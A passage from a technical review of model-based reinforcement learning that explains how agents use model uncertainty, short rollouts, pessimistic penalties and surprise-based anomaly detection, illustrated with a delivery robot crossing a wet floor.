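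These correlations are close to zero, which suggests that uncertainty is mostly unrelated to collisions here, rather than a reliable sign of safety. If the two sets of episodes were independent, the rise from 26% to 34% would be about 1.75 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Wang used the same starting conditions for both sets, which could make a paired test more sensitive, but reports no such test for this comparison.

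The lidar term succeeded in the main experiments, where the planner's basic cost includes only the distance to the goal and the effort of moving. Without an added term, the planner has no reason to avoid obstacles. The lidar term penalises plans that come close to the obstacles' currently observed positions, while the uncertainty term adds no information about those positions. The test therefore shows that model uncertainty cannot replace information about where obstacles are, but not whether an uncertainty penalty would help a planner that already avoids known obstacles.

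Wang limits the conclusion to tasks where the agent cannot observe everything and where costs change abruptly, as they do at the edge of an obstacle. All four models were well calibrated by Wang's test, so poor calibration does not explain the results. Likewise, in the corridor, a calibrated model can predict with high confidence that the agent will crash into the closed glass door, but the planner will avoid the crash only if crashing has a cost.

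A summary of prediction error, such as the median, can also be misleading about the risk of failure. *Same World, Different Knowledge* (2026) gave a fixed world model wrong values for mass and thrust, first in one direction and then in the other. The condition with the lower median prediction error had the lower success rate, but its largest errors were larger than those in the other condition.

### Calibrating the choice between two policies

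If the agent needs uncertainty for a decision, an engineer can calibrate the decision directly. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) does this for the choice between a current policy and a proposed replacement. The model predicts how much better the replacement is. The method then uses earlier comparisons, for which the true gain is known, to bound the error in the next prediction.

In the simplest version, B is the k-th smallest of the earlier errors, with

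k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the accepted chance that the true error exceeds B. With 19 earlier comparisons and α = 0.1, k is 18, so B is the second-largest error. The full method also adjusts B by an uncertainty score for each comparison. The agent adopts the new policy only if the predicted gain is larger than B plus an allowance for estimation error.

The delivery robot's model predicts that the straight route is better than the detour by 8.18 − 7.86, or 0.32. If B is 0.5, this advantage is too small for the robot to switch, so it keeps to the detour. That is the right decision, because the straight route is actually worse by 2.13. But the guarantee applies only if the new comparison is of the same kind as the 19 earlier ones. If those were all between routes on dry floor, B might be only 0.1, and the robot would switch to the straight route.

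### How the findings fit together

The four main studies tested different things:

| Study | Model | Prediction length | Starting states | What counted as error or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | State-predicting ensemble | One step, restarted each time | States that imagined rollouts visited | Wrong next state |
| Berger and colleagues | Latent model with five extra networks | 50 steps | Lowest and highest disagreement | Wrong body position |
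| Hansen and Wang | Video model | 24-frame sequences | Held-out data from the training tasks | Images little better than a repeated frame |
| Wang | Mainly a three-member ensemble | Ten-step plans | States in a navigation task | Collision |

The first two results are compatible because they concern predictions of different lengths. Disagreement can correctly indicate that the next step is easy to predict even when the rollout has already diverged from the real trajectory. Berger and colleagues accept that disagreement is informative about single steps, and relied on this to select their starting states.

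Architecture probably also affects whether reported uncertainty tracks error. When a state-predicting model makes errors, its rollout can move further and further from the training data, where the members of an ensemble are more likely to disagree, so disagreement can rise with the error. A latent model that pulls rollouts back to familiar states looks more stable, but its growing error no longer raises disagreement in this way. *SmallWorlds* (2025) found a similar contrast in error growth. MoSim, which predicts each state only from the one before, was accurate at first, but its error then grew exponentially. The error of three other models grew much less, possibly because they gradually lost information about the starting state and relied on general patterns in the dynamics. Stable predictions are therefore not evidence that a rollout still matches reality.

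The choice of test cases may explain much of the difference between the results of Berger and colleagues and those of Hansen and Wang. Hansen and Wang's correlation of 0.80 compares sequences from 200 very different tasks, so a signal can score well by separating easy tasks from hard ones. Berger and colleagues tracked disagreement over time within single rollouts. A signal could correctly rate a cluttered warehouse as harder to predict than an empty corridor and still fail to show at which step a corridor rollout went wrong.

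Wang's results differ from the rest because a collision is not a prediction error. Even a perfect measure of model error would not show that the glass door is dangerous. On the wet patch, however, the robot fails exactly where its model is wrong, so an uncertainty penalty could help there if the ensemble's predictions for wet floor disagreed.

Wang recommends checking a proposed risk signal against recorded failures before giving it to a planner, and rejecting it if its score for separating failures from successes is below 0.65. Model uncertainty scored 0.60 in the navigation task and would have failed this check. The delivery robot's engineers could use the same check for collisions with trolleys or doors if they have recorded any. They could not use it for the wet patch, because the robot has never driven there and their records contain no spins.

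## Limiting how far the agent relies on its model

An uncertainty estimate helps an agent only if the agent relies less on its model where the estimate is high. The agent can shorten its imagined rollouts, give doubtful predictions less weight in training, or lower the score of plans that depend on them. Each method reduces the harm from model errors, but also makes the agent use some correct predictions less.

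### Short rollouts from real states

Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), introduced by Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) in *When to Trust Your Model*, uses its model for only a few steps at a time. The agent acts in the environment, stores every transition, and trains an ensemble of networks that output variances, like the one in PETS. It then picks stored states at random and runs the model for k steps from each under its current policy, choosing a random network for every prediction. Soft Actor-Critic, a model-free method, updates the policy and value function on the imagined transitions.

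Rollouts can be much shorter than the task because they can branch from any stored state. The delivery robot needs 24 steps to reach the door by the detour, but with k = 1 it can simulate a single step from each recorded position along the way. The value function links these steps by estimating the return from the state where each rollout stops.

Janner and colleagues derived a bound that shows what the choice of k trades off:

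J ≥ J_branch − 2r_max [γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1 − γ)² + γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) + kε_m/(1 − γ)]

J is the policy's real return, J_branch is its return under the branching scheme, and r_max is the largest reward. ε_π measures how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, and ε_m is the model's one-step error under the new policy. Both ε_π and ε_m are total variation distances, as in the simulation lemma.

The first two terms in the brackets add up to γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)². They shrink as k grows, because the stored states come from the old policy and a longer rollout gives the new one more time to take effect. The last term grows with k because model errors accumulate. Adding one more step to a rollout of length k therefore improves the bound as long as

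γᵏε_π > ε_m

With γ = 0.99, a policy change of 0.10 and a model error of 0.09, the best rollout length is 11 steps. With a model error of 0.05 it is 69 steps, and with an error of 0.10 or more, under the bound it is best not to use the model at all.

The bound is too loose to set k in practice. In the 11-step example, it allows for a loss of almost 2,000 times the largest reward, although no return can exceed 100 times that reward. An earlier version was even more pessimistic. It assumed that the model's error could rise by twice the policy change, so each additional step added more to the bound on the loss than it removed, and the best k was always zero. Janner and colleagues then measured how a model's error grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. Models trained on more data started with lower errors, which also grew more slowly. They used this result to justify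 the less pessimistic bound.

Short rollouts also worked best in their experiments on the hopper. The best schedule lengthened rollouts gradually from 1 step to 15 during training, but using single-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, yet the policy learned less well from them than from shorter ones. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful.

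On the simulated ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as Soft Actor-Critic did after 3 million. MBPO makes 20 to 40 policy updates per real step, far more than usual, so Janner and colleagues tested whether the extra updates alone could explain the gain. When they gave Soft Actor-Critic a similar number of updates without imagined data, it learned only slightly faster. They also found little sign of model exploitation. On the hopper, returns in the model and in the environment were highly correlated, and across tasks the model tended to underestimate returns.

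### Stopping where the model is uncertain

A fixed rollout length doesn't account for the model being more accurate in some places than in others. If the robot's rollouts all last ten steps, those along the dry strip stop too early and those across the wet patch stop too late. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) presents MACURA, which keeps MBPO's design but ends each rollout when the ensemble members' predictions differ too much.

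At every step, MACURA compares the Gaussians that each pair of networks predicts and averages a divergence over all pairs. It stops the rollout and discards the latest prediction if this average reaches a threshold κ. To set the threshold, the agent looks at the first step of each rollout, which starts from a real state and so should be fairly reliable. It finds the level û that 95% of these first steps stay below, averages it over all K rounds of rollouts so far, and multiplies by a factor ξ that the engineer chooses:

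κ = (ξ/K) Σ ûₖ

If û was 2.0, 2.4 and 1.6 in three rounds and ξ is 2, the threshold is 4. A rollout on dry floor with a disagreement of 1 at each step would continue, and one that reached a disagreement of 6 on the wet patch would stop there. MACURA also stops every rollout after ten steps, because small errors can add up even when each prediction is good.

Frauenknecht and colleagues support the method with a bound that counts only errors inside the trusted region. If δ is the largest one-step error there and a rollout has n steps, the loss is at most

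2r_max δ (1 + 2γ + 3γ² + … + nγⁿ⁻¹)

With δ = 0.01, n = 10 and γ = 0.99, this is about 1.04 times the largest reward, or 11% of the most the agent could earn in ten steps. The guarantee holds only if both the real and imagined trajectories stay inside the trusted region, but the agent can check only the imagined one. If the imagined robot stays on the dry strip while the same commands would take the real one onto the wet patch, MACURA will not stop the rollout.

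On most of the simulated robots tested, MACURA learned faster than MBPO and reached a higher final performance. Part of the advantage came from exploration, because in the main comparison MACURA added random variation to its actions in the environment and MBPO did not. When Frauenknecht and colleagues removed this variation on a simulated humanoid, MACURA's performance fell substantially.

They also varied ξ on the humanoid. Learning became unstable when ξ was high, as one would expect if the policy exploits the model's errors, but also when ξ was low. They suspect that the very strict stopping at low ξ leaves a narrow set of imagined transitions, and that the value function overfits to them.

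*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Infoprop, which assesses the model's uncertainty at each step, as MACURA does, but also tracks the total over the rollout. Infoprop addresses a flaw in trajectory sampling, which PETS and MBPO use to generate rollouts. Trajectory sampling draws each prediction from a randomly chosen network. This mixes the environment's noise with the networks' disagreement, so imagined states spread out more than real ones would.

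Infoprop treats a sampled prediction as a noisy reading of what the environment would have done. Suppose the ensemble's combined estimate is that the robot will travel 1.0 metre in the next second, with a noise variance of 0.04 and a disagreement variance of 0.02, as in the earlier example. If a randomly chosen network produces a sample of 1.3 metres, the standard formulas for Gaussians attribute 0.04/0.06, or two-thirds, of the deviation to real noise:

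estimate = 1.0 + (0.04/0.06) × (1.3 − 1.0) = 1.2

remaining variance = (0.04 × 0.02)/0.06 = 0.013

Infoprop draws the next state from a Gaussian with this mean and variance. Over many samples, the variance of the imagined positions is 0.04, the same as that of the noise alone. The remaining variance measures how uncertain the agent is about what the environment would have done. It would be zero if the networks agreed exactly.

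Infoprop converts the remaining uncertainty at each step into an entropy, a measure of lost information. It stops the rollout when the information loss at one step or the running total passes a limit, and sets both limits from the model's predictions on recorded data. The running total matters when a rollout passes through unfamiliar states and returns to familiar ones. If the networks disagree on the wet patch, the loss from those steps still counts once the imagined robot is back on dry floor.

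On the hopper, Infoprop's rollouts lasted up to 100 steps, compared with 11 for MBPO and at most 10 for MACURA. The rollouts also stayed closer to the real distribution for the state variable that Frauenknecht and colleagues plotted. Agents trained on them matched or outperformed MACURA on several tasks. More realistic rollouts are evidently not enough by themselves, however, because learning was unstable on the humanoid. The likely cause, according to Frauenknecht and colleagues, is again an overfitted value function.

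Infoprop also assumes that the ensemble's average prediction is unbiased wherever the agent uses it. If five networks all make the same predictions for a wet floor as for a dry one, their average is biased even though they agree, so neither Infoprop nor MACURA would stop the rollout.

### Giving uncertain predictions less weight

Stopping is all or nothing, whereas weighting lets the agent keep a doubtful prediction and learn less from it. STEVE, which Buckman and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses weights to improve the targets from which a value function learns. It starts from estimates like those that Filos and colleagues compared, which imagine different numbers of steps before applying the value function. STEVE calculates every estimate with several models and value functions, then combines the averages Tᵢ using their variances Vᵢ:

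target = Σ (Tᵢ/Vᵢ) / Σ (1/Vᵢ)

Suppose the robot's estimates are 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0, with variances of 1.0, 0.25 and 0.5. The weights are the inverses of the variances, 1, 4 and 2, so the target is 57/7, or about 8.14. If the models' estimates for a long rollout differ widely, that estimate's variance is high and the target depends mostly on shorter rollouts.

Janner and colleagues report that MBPO outperformed STEVE, but the two use different algorithms to learn the policy, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of STEVE's weighting. In a more direct comparison, they added value targets from fixed-length rollouts to Soft Actor-Critic, and a single imagined step was again surprisingly hard to beat.

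WIMLE applies weights to the imagined transitions themselves. Its model can also represent several distinct outcomes, which a Gaussian can't. Each network g takes a state, an action and a random input z, and different values of z can give different next states and rewards. For each recorded outcome yᵢ, training draws a handful of random inputs and adjusts the network using only the closest prediction:

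loss = Σᵢ minⱼ ‖g(sᵢ, aᵢ, zⱼ) − yᵢ‖²

Suppose the robot has now recorded slides of 0.5 metres to either side on the wet patch, and for five random inputs the network predicts sideways movements of −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4 metres. If the recorded slide was to the right, training moves the 0.4 towards 0.5, and if it was to the left, training moves the −0.3 towards −0.5. With enough examples, the predictions form two groups, and few are left in the middle, where the robot never ends up.

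Aghabozorgi and colleagues train seven such networks and draw several predictions from each. The standard deviation σ of all these predictions, averaged over the state variables and the reward, sets the weight of the imagined transition:

w = 1/(σ + 1)

A transition with σ = 0 has a weight of 1, one with σ = 1 has a weight of 1/2, and one with σ = 3 has a weight of 1/4. Real transitions always have a weight of 1. When the agent trains its value function, it multiplies each squared error by the transition's weight.

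There are proofs that positive weights do not change the solution the value function is trained toward, and that for a linear value function, weights of 1/σ² give the most precise estimate from noisy data. WIMLE's formula ranks the data in the same order, but its weights fall much more slowly as σ grows. The proof about precision assumes that the errors average to zero, which is true of wheel slips but not of a model that always predicts a clean crossing.

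Giving imagined transitions low weights slows the learning of a false value and reduces its influence on nearby states, but it can't correct the value when there is no better data to outweigh it. If all the robot's transitions on the wet patch are imagined and they all have a weight of 0.25, an accurate fit to them gives the same values as a weight of 1 would.

In tests on 40 simulated control tasks, with ten training runs on each, WIMLE generally matched or beat strong model-free and model-based methods. Its largest gains came on bodies that are difficult to control, such as dogs and humanoids. On HumanoidBench, a set of 14 humanoid tasks, it solved eight, while the model-free methods SimbaV2 and BRO solved five and four.

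Aghabozorgi and colleagues tested the components separately on one task, making a humanoid run. With all weights set to 1, the agent learned more slowly, and early in training it could do worse than an agent with no model. A version with Gaussian networks also did much worse, even with weighting. Performance improved as rollouts lengthened from one step to four and then six, and held steady at eight. These results suggest that both the weights and the separate outcomes matter on this task, but they don't show how much either contributes on the other 39 tasks.

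The weights were also least reliable early in training, when the networks had been trained on little data. They could be high for a short time before dropping, and then rose again as the model improved. An agent that trusts these weights can therefore rely heavily on its model before the model has become accurate.

### Penalties in offline learning

All these agents could still collect data during training, so a mistaken crossing of the wet patch would at least produce a record of what happened. An offline agent has no such chance before it is deployed. Two methods from 2020 therefore make the model itself pessimistic. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from every predicted reward:

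r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u is the model's uncertainty about the step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent then trains as usual in the penalised model.

Suppose that, in the model, a wet route has a return of 10 and a total uncertainty of 3, while a dry route has a return of 8 and a total uncertainty of 0.5. (To keep the sums simple, the uncertainties are already discounted.) With λ = 1, the scores are

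wet route: 10 − 1 × 3 = 7

dry route: 8 − 1 × 0.5 = 7.5

The robot now prefers the dry route. It would still choose the wet route with any λ below 0.8, such as 0.5. The result also depends on the units of reward. If the engineers doubled every reward and left λ at 1, the wet route would score 17 and the dry route 15.5, so the robot would go back to the wet route.

MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, uses a threshold instead. When the members of an ensemble disagree by more than the threshold, the rollout enters a halt state with a low reward and stays there. If each wet step has an uncertainty of 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, the imagined robot halts on its first wet step, however valuable the parcel is. Under MOPO, a high enough reward could still justify that step.

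Both methods aim for an estimate of each policy's return that is unlikely to be too high. In MOReL, if the halt state is as bad as anything that could really happen, halting can only lower a policy's score. The score is then roughly a lower bound on the real return, provided that the threshold catches every serious error. In MOPO, the penalty at each step has to be at least as large as the damage that the model's error could do there. If the ensemble wrongly agrees that the agent will cross a wet floor cleanly, MOReL's threshold misses the error and MOPO's penalty is too small.

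Pessimism can work well on benchmarks. D4RL is a standard collection of offline datasets, scored so that 100 corresponds to an expert. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists results for 12 of its datasets of simulated walking, running and hopping. The pessimistic method MOPO averages 70.3, compared with 36.5 for agents that imitate the recorded behaviour.

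### The edge-of-reach problem

If such penalties work by protecting the agent from model errors, a perfect model should need none. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator that had produced the data and leaving the rest of the training procedure unchanged. With no model error, the uncertainty is zero and the penalties vanish, so all methods of this kind become the same procedure. They compared it with the published results of MOBILE, one of the strongest penalty methods, and with their own alternative, RAVL:

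| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Same procedure, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

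"Medium" data come from a moderately skilled policy. With a perfect model, performance collapsed on the hopper and the two-legged walker, but it fell much less on the half-cheetah.

Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to the short rollouts that these methods share with MBPO. Suppose the robot's rollouts last two steps, and a spot in the middle of the wet patch is two steps from the nearest recorded state. The imagined robot can reach this spot only at the end of a rollout. Training uses the spot's estimated value to update the estimate for the state before it, but never updates the spot's own estimate, because no imagined step starts there. Sims and colleagues call such a state edge-of-reach.

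No delivery can be worth more than 10, but the value network may give the spot a value of 12. Training then moves the value of the state before it towards 0.99 × 12, or 11.88. The policy learns to drive to the spot, and no later experience contradicts the estimate. Because one network produces all the values, raising those of neighbouring states can also raise the value of the spot, and the cycle repeats.

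This explanation fits the values that the failing agents learned. The rewards in the rollouts would have had to be around 100 million to produce values that high, but they stayed below 10. Sims and colleagues also built a simple two-dimensional task in which rollouts lasted 10 steps and real episodes lasted 30. Training failed there too, even with perfect dynamics. The agent learned the task when they inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training.

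RAVL prevents the overestimation by training several value networks and using the lowest of their estimates:

target = r + γ min Qᵢ(s′, a′)

RAVL uses the lowest estimate from several value networks in its training target, so if three networks value a state at 12, 7 and 9, the target uses 7. The networks tend to agree about states they have trained on and differ about edge-of-reach states, so taking the minimum lowers the estimate mainly where it is unreliable. With learned models, RAVL largely matched the best penalty methods on D4RL without penalizing model uncertainty.

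Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier penalties worked largely by accident. Model uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, which is also where edge-of-reach states tend to be. They found a positive correlation between the usual penalties and RAVL's own correction. The evidence is strong for these benchmarks, where learned models are very accurate, but they acknowledge that other tasks could have both model error and the edge-of-reach problem.

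The wet patch is such a case. With two-step rollouts, the robot may overestimate the value of a spot it can barely reach. Rollouts long enough to cross the whole patch remove this edge-of-reach problem there, because the agent trains on every wet state. But the agent then trains on false crossings, and several value networks that learn from them will agree. RAVL corrects guesses about states beyond the end of a rollout, but not errors within it.

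### Averaging over models instead of assuming the worst

If short rollouts cause the overestimation, longer ones might remove the need for penalties. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* develops this idea into an algorithm called NEUBAY. The paper contrasts two objectives for an agent whose data are compatible with many models m:

pessimistic: choose π to maximise the lowest J(π, m) over all m

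Bayesian: choose π to maximise the average J(π, m) over all m

The pessimistic agent prepares for the worst plausible environment, while the Bayesian agent weighs the plausible environments by their probability. Because its policy has a memory, the Bayesian agent can also find out after deployment which of them it is in.

An experiment with two slot machines shows the difference. The training data cover only one of them, which pays out half the time. An ensemble of reward models disagreed roughly ten times as much about the unseen machine as about the familiar one, so an agent with a large enough penalty always played the familiar one. The Bayesian agent tried the unseen machine briefly and then kept to whichever was better. Suppose each agent has 100 turns and the Bayesian agent uses 10 of them for the trial. Playing only the familiar machine wins about 50 times. If the unseen machine pays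 out 90% of the time, the Bayesian agent wins about 90 times, a gain of 40. If it pays out 10% of the time, the agent wins about 46 times, a loss of 4.

For tasks with many steps, NEUBAY trains 100 networks and uses a single network throughout each rollout. The rollout ends when disagreement among the networks exceeds the highest level found in the recorded data, with no fixed cap on its length. Long rollouts reduce overestimation because they give less weight to the value estimate at the end of the rollout, which is the part of the training target most likely to be too high. After H steps, this estimate has a weight of γᴴ. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.37 after 100 and 0.08 after 256. A long rollout replaces most of the estimate with predicted rewards, which helps only if the model is still accurate that far ahead. To help keep the model accurate over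 long rollouts, NEUBAY uses layer normalisation in its networks.

In the experiments, a quarter of the rollouts typically lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. With the normal threshold, the average score on 12 D4RL datasets was 80.1. Stopping rollouts earlier, at the level of disagreement that 99% of recorded steps stay below, lowered the average to 45.1, and using the 90% level lowered it to 22.5. In the failed runs, the value estimates were far above the returns the agents earned, as the edge-of-reach explanation predicts.

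NEUBAY did not beat pessimistic methods overall. The best of them averaged 83.6 on the same 12 datasets. On NeoRL, a benchmark with narrower data, NEUBAY averaged 64.7 and the best rival averaged 73.3. In a set of mazes, NEUBAY scored 28.8 and the best rival scored 64.9. NEUBAY had the highest average on 7 of 33 datasets, but only three of these gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets of low-quality behaviour and 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage.

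The most direct test of pessimism added a penalty to NEUBAY itself and left everything else unchanged. The penalty is λ times the disagreement, divided by its average on the recorded data:

| Tasks | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking, running and hopping | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking, running and hopping | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
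| Handling objects with a robot hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The last two rows leave out tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero. Strong penalties lowered every average, but their effect varied widely between datasets. On the hopper with medium data, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison also favours λ = 0, because the researchers tuned the other settings without a penalty and did not retune them.

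The role of memory is less clear. Removing it lowered the agent's score from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL tasks but raised it slightly on NeoRL, from 64.7 to 66.8. Long rollouts thus seem to explain more of the results on these two benchmarks than adapting after deployment does. In the mazes, however, the agent without memory scored only 1.3.

Neither side of the debate has shown that an engineer could choose the right settings offline. The researchers tuned two of NEUBAY's settings separately for each dataset, using the policy's performance in the real environment. They note that this is common practice, including for the pessimistic methods in their comparison. The delivery robot's engineers could not choose λ this way without letting the robot drive across the wet patch.

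So far, there is good evidence against pessimism as a universal rule, but only weak support for abandoning it. Long rollouts can control overestimation without a penalty when the model is accurate and disagreement within its ensemble is informative. With narrow data, the strongest pessimistic methods still do better on average.

### The cost of caution

An uncertainty penalty counts against all unfamiliar actions, including those that would have turned out well. This matters most when the recorded behaviour was poor, because the best actions are then likely to be missing from the data. In NEUBAY's tests, heavy penalties significantly worsened performance on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets. Frauenknecht and colleagues point out that, while an agent is still collecting data, penalties can also discourage it from visiting the places where its model most needs improvement.

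In the corridor, caution is cheap. The straight route is worth 8.18 if the wet floor is harmless and 5.73 if the robot spins on 30% of its crossings, while the detour is always worth 7.86. A robot that takes the detour unnecessarily loses 0.32, and one that crosses a slippery patch loses 2.13. If p is the probability that the patch is slippery, a robot that averages over the two possibilities should cross when

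8.18 − 2.45p > 7.86

which means when p is below about 13%. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour even if p is 1%.

Now suppose the detour takes 100 steps, so that it is worth 3.66. Crossing is then better even if the patch is slippery, since it would still be worth 5.73. A robot that plans for the worse of these two possibilities would therefore cross. But a penalty on uncertainty depends only on how unfamiliar the floor is to the model, not on how slippery it could plausibly be, so with a large enough λ the robot would still take the detour.

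Averaging has its own risk, because the agent can learn from an unfamiliar action only by trying it. An agent that loses a turn at one slot machine can go back to the other, but a robot that spins into a wall may not be able to make another delivery. Unless the robot's rewards account for those lost deliveries, the average will overstate the value of the crossing.

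## Detecting prediction errors while the agent acts

Penalties and short rollouts limit how much an agent relies on its model before the agent has seen the result of an action. A robot can also check its model against its sensors while driving. It predicts the next state, acts, and compares the prediction with what it observes.

Suppose the delivery robot's model predicts a 99% chance that it will cross the wet patch cleanly and a 1% chance that it will spin. An ensemble trained on the same drives may agree, so a warning based on uncertainty is unlikely. If the wheels then spin, surprise will be high because the observation is far from the prediction. Surprise can therefore reveal errors that all the networks share and that a warning based on uncertainty would miss, but only after the robot has acted, when a warning can no longer prevent damage from that action.

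### Two measures of surprise

The simpler measure is the prediction residual, the difference between the predicted and observed values. If the model predicts that the robot will travel 50 centimetres and it travels 20, the residual is 30 centimetres. The residual rises when the model is wrong, when a wheel slips by chance and when a sensor misreads. It does not depend on how confident the model was.

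World models with a latent state offer another measure, the KL term from their training loss, which compares the posterior with the prior:

surprise = KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)]

If the prior and posterior are Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, KL surprise equals the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². A gap of 2 centimetres gives 2 nats if σ is 1 centimetre, but 0.08 nats if σ is 5 centimetres. KL surprise therefore rises most when a confident prior is wrong. On the wet patch, the prior probability of a spin was 0.01, so an image that makes a spin certain gives −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats, compared with 0.01 nats for an image that makes a clean crossing certain.

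The KL divergence reflects only information that the encoder keeps in the latent state. If the encoder leaves out the shine of a wet floor, a new leak won't raise the divergence until the robot's wheels slip. The difference between the predicted and real images would increase when the shine appears, but also whenever a shadow passes.

### Monitoring a deployed policy

Engineers usually stop using a Dreamer agent's world model once training ends, because the policy can act without imagining anything. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, proposed keeping it running, so that a robot could make an emergency stop when the discrepancy passes a threshold. At every step, a trained DreamerV3 agent imagines the next 16 steps under its own policy. Once those steps have passed in reality, the monitor averages the absolute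 residuals:

eₜ = (1/16) Σ |x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ|

Domberg and Schildbach changed the physics of simulated robots partway through a run. When they increased gravity by 50%, a two-legged walker dropped to its knees. Each time it tried to get up and fell again, the prediction error rose. In another task, where an arm had to hold a ball at a target, tripling the gear ratio of the elbow joint more than doubled the smoothed error, to about 1.0. They also hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick. The error peaked clearly and returned to its earlier level once the drone rebalanced.

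They report neither a threshold value nor an actual stop, and the arm experiment suggests that a threshold would be hard to choose. Earlier in the same run, the smoothed error had peaked at about 1.5 while the undamaged arm was finding and lifting the ball. A threshold low enough to detect the elbow fault would therefore have stopped the arm before the fault occurred. A threshold that varied with the phase of the task might avoid this.

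Averaging over 16 steps also delays the alarm. Suppose the delivery robot's error is 0.2 on dry steps and 1.0 on wet ones, and the threshold is 0.5. After the four steps of the crossing, the average covers 12 dry steps and 4 wet ones and is only 0.4.

Averaging over many sensor readings can hide a fault too. If the robot measures 20 quantities and the prediction for one of them is off by 1.0, the average error rises by only 0.05. Domberg and Schildbach could not distinguish some changes from noise using the overall error, but the errors in individual variables often revealed them. They also caution that the size of an error does not measure its danger. In a car, for example, a sideways deviation is usually more serious than a lengthwise one, because the driver has less direct control over it.

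### A detection rule without a tuned threshold

To tune a threshold, an engineer needs some idea of how large an unexpected change will be. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, avoided this by comparing surprise with other quantities from the same model. Their paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, defines a novelty as a lasting change in how the environment looks or behaves. Their rule treats an observation as normal if

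KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ q(z | h₀, x)]

where h₀ is an empty memory. The left side is the usual surprise. The right side measures how much the image helps on its own, by comparing a guess from neither image nor memory with a guess from the image alone.

In a familiar corridor, the memory predicts the new latent state well, and the image alone is also informative. The left side might be 1 and the right side 10 − 3 = 7, so the rule raises no alarm. After a change, the memory predicts the wrong state and the model interprets the image less well. If the left side rises to 9 and the right side falls to 10 − 6 = 4, the rule raises an alarm. When the image makes the guess worse than having no image, the right side is negative. The left side is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so the rule always raises an alarm in this case.

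The researchers built the rule on DreamerV2 and compared it with two methods that need tuning. PP-MARE decodes the prior and the posterior into images and raises an alarm if their average pixel difference is too large. RIQN uses an ensemble of five models to predict each feature of the next observation, then applies an algorithm called CUSUM to the errors. CUSUM keeps a running sum:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − Δ)

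The allowance Δ absorbs ordinary errors, and the alarm sounds when S passes a threshold λ.

These are the false-alarm rates in unchanged environments:

| Environment | KL rule | PP-MARE | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, a small maze with a locked door | at most 1% | 3% | 52% |
| Boxing | at most 1% | 4% | 17% |
| Kangaroo | at most 1% | at most 1% | 39% |
| Freeway | at most 1% | at most 1% | 24% |
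| SeaQuest | at most 1% | at most 1% | 43% |
| DeepMind Control tasks, average | at most 1% | at most 1% | 27.5% |

Even a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step could be too high for a robot that stops at every alarm. If false alarms were independent across steps, 21% of 24-step deliveries would include at least one.

The KL rule detected some kinds of change much faster than others. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, it reacted as soon as the cars became invisible. Lower friction, the closest match to a wet floor, took an average of 17 steps to detect on a simulated walker and 60 on a humanoid. The delivery robot crosses its wet patch in four steps. When the researchers changed the joint damping of a four-legged robot, the average delay was about 90 steps for a change in one direction and 113 for a change in the other. Surprise separated the changed robot from the normal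 one with a score of 0.51, barely above chance. On the cart-pole, RIQN usually reacted sooner than the KL rule, but its false-alarm rate there was as high as 68%, and a detector that raises alarms constantly will have short delays even if it can't recognize a change.

The rule can also signal a change in the world when the agent is only seeing something for the first time. In the maze, an agent that always started to the left of a door had never seen the door's other side, so its detector flagged that view as novel. In a test with a disabled goal, this limited the rule's accuracy to 0.49. Training the agent from both sides of the map raised it to 0.91. Similarly, the delivery robot's wet patch has been there all along, but a detector would react to the first crossing much as it would to a new leak.

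### Filtering out corrupted observations

A surprising observation may come from a faulty sensor rather than an error in the model. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) used surprise to decide which observations a DreamerV3 agent should ignore.

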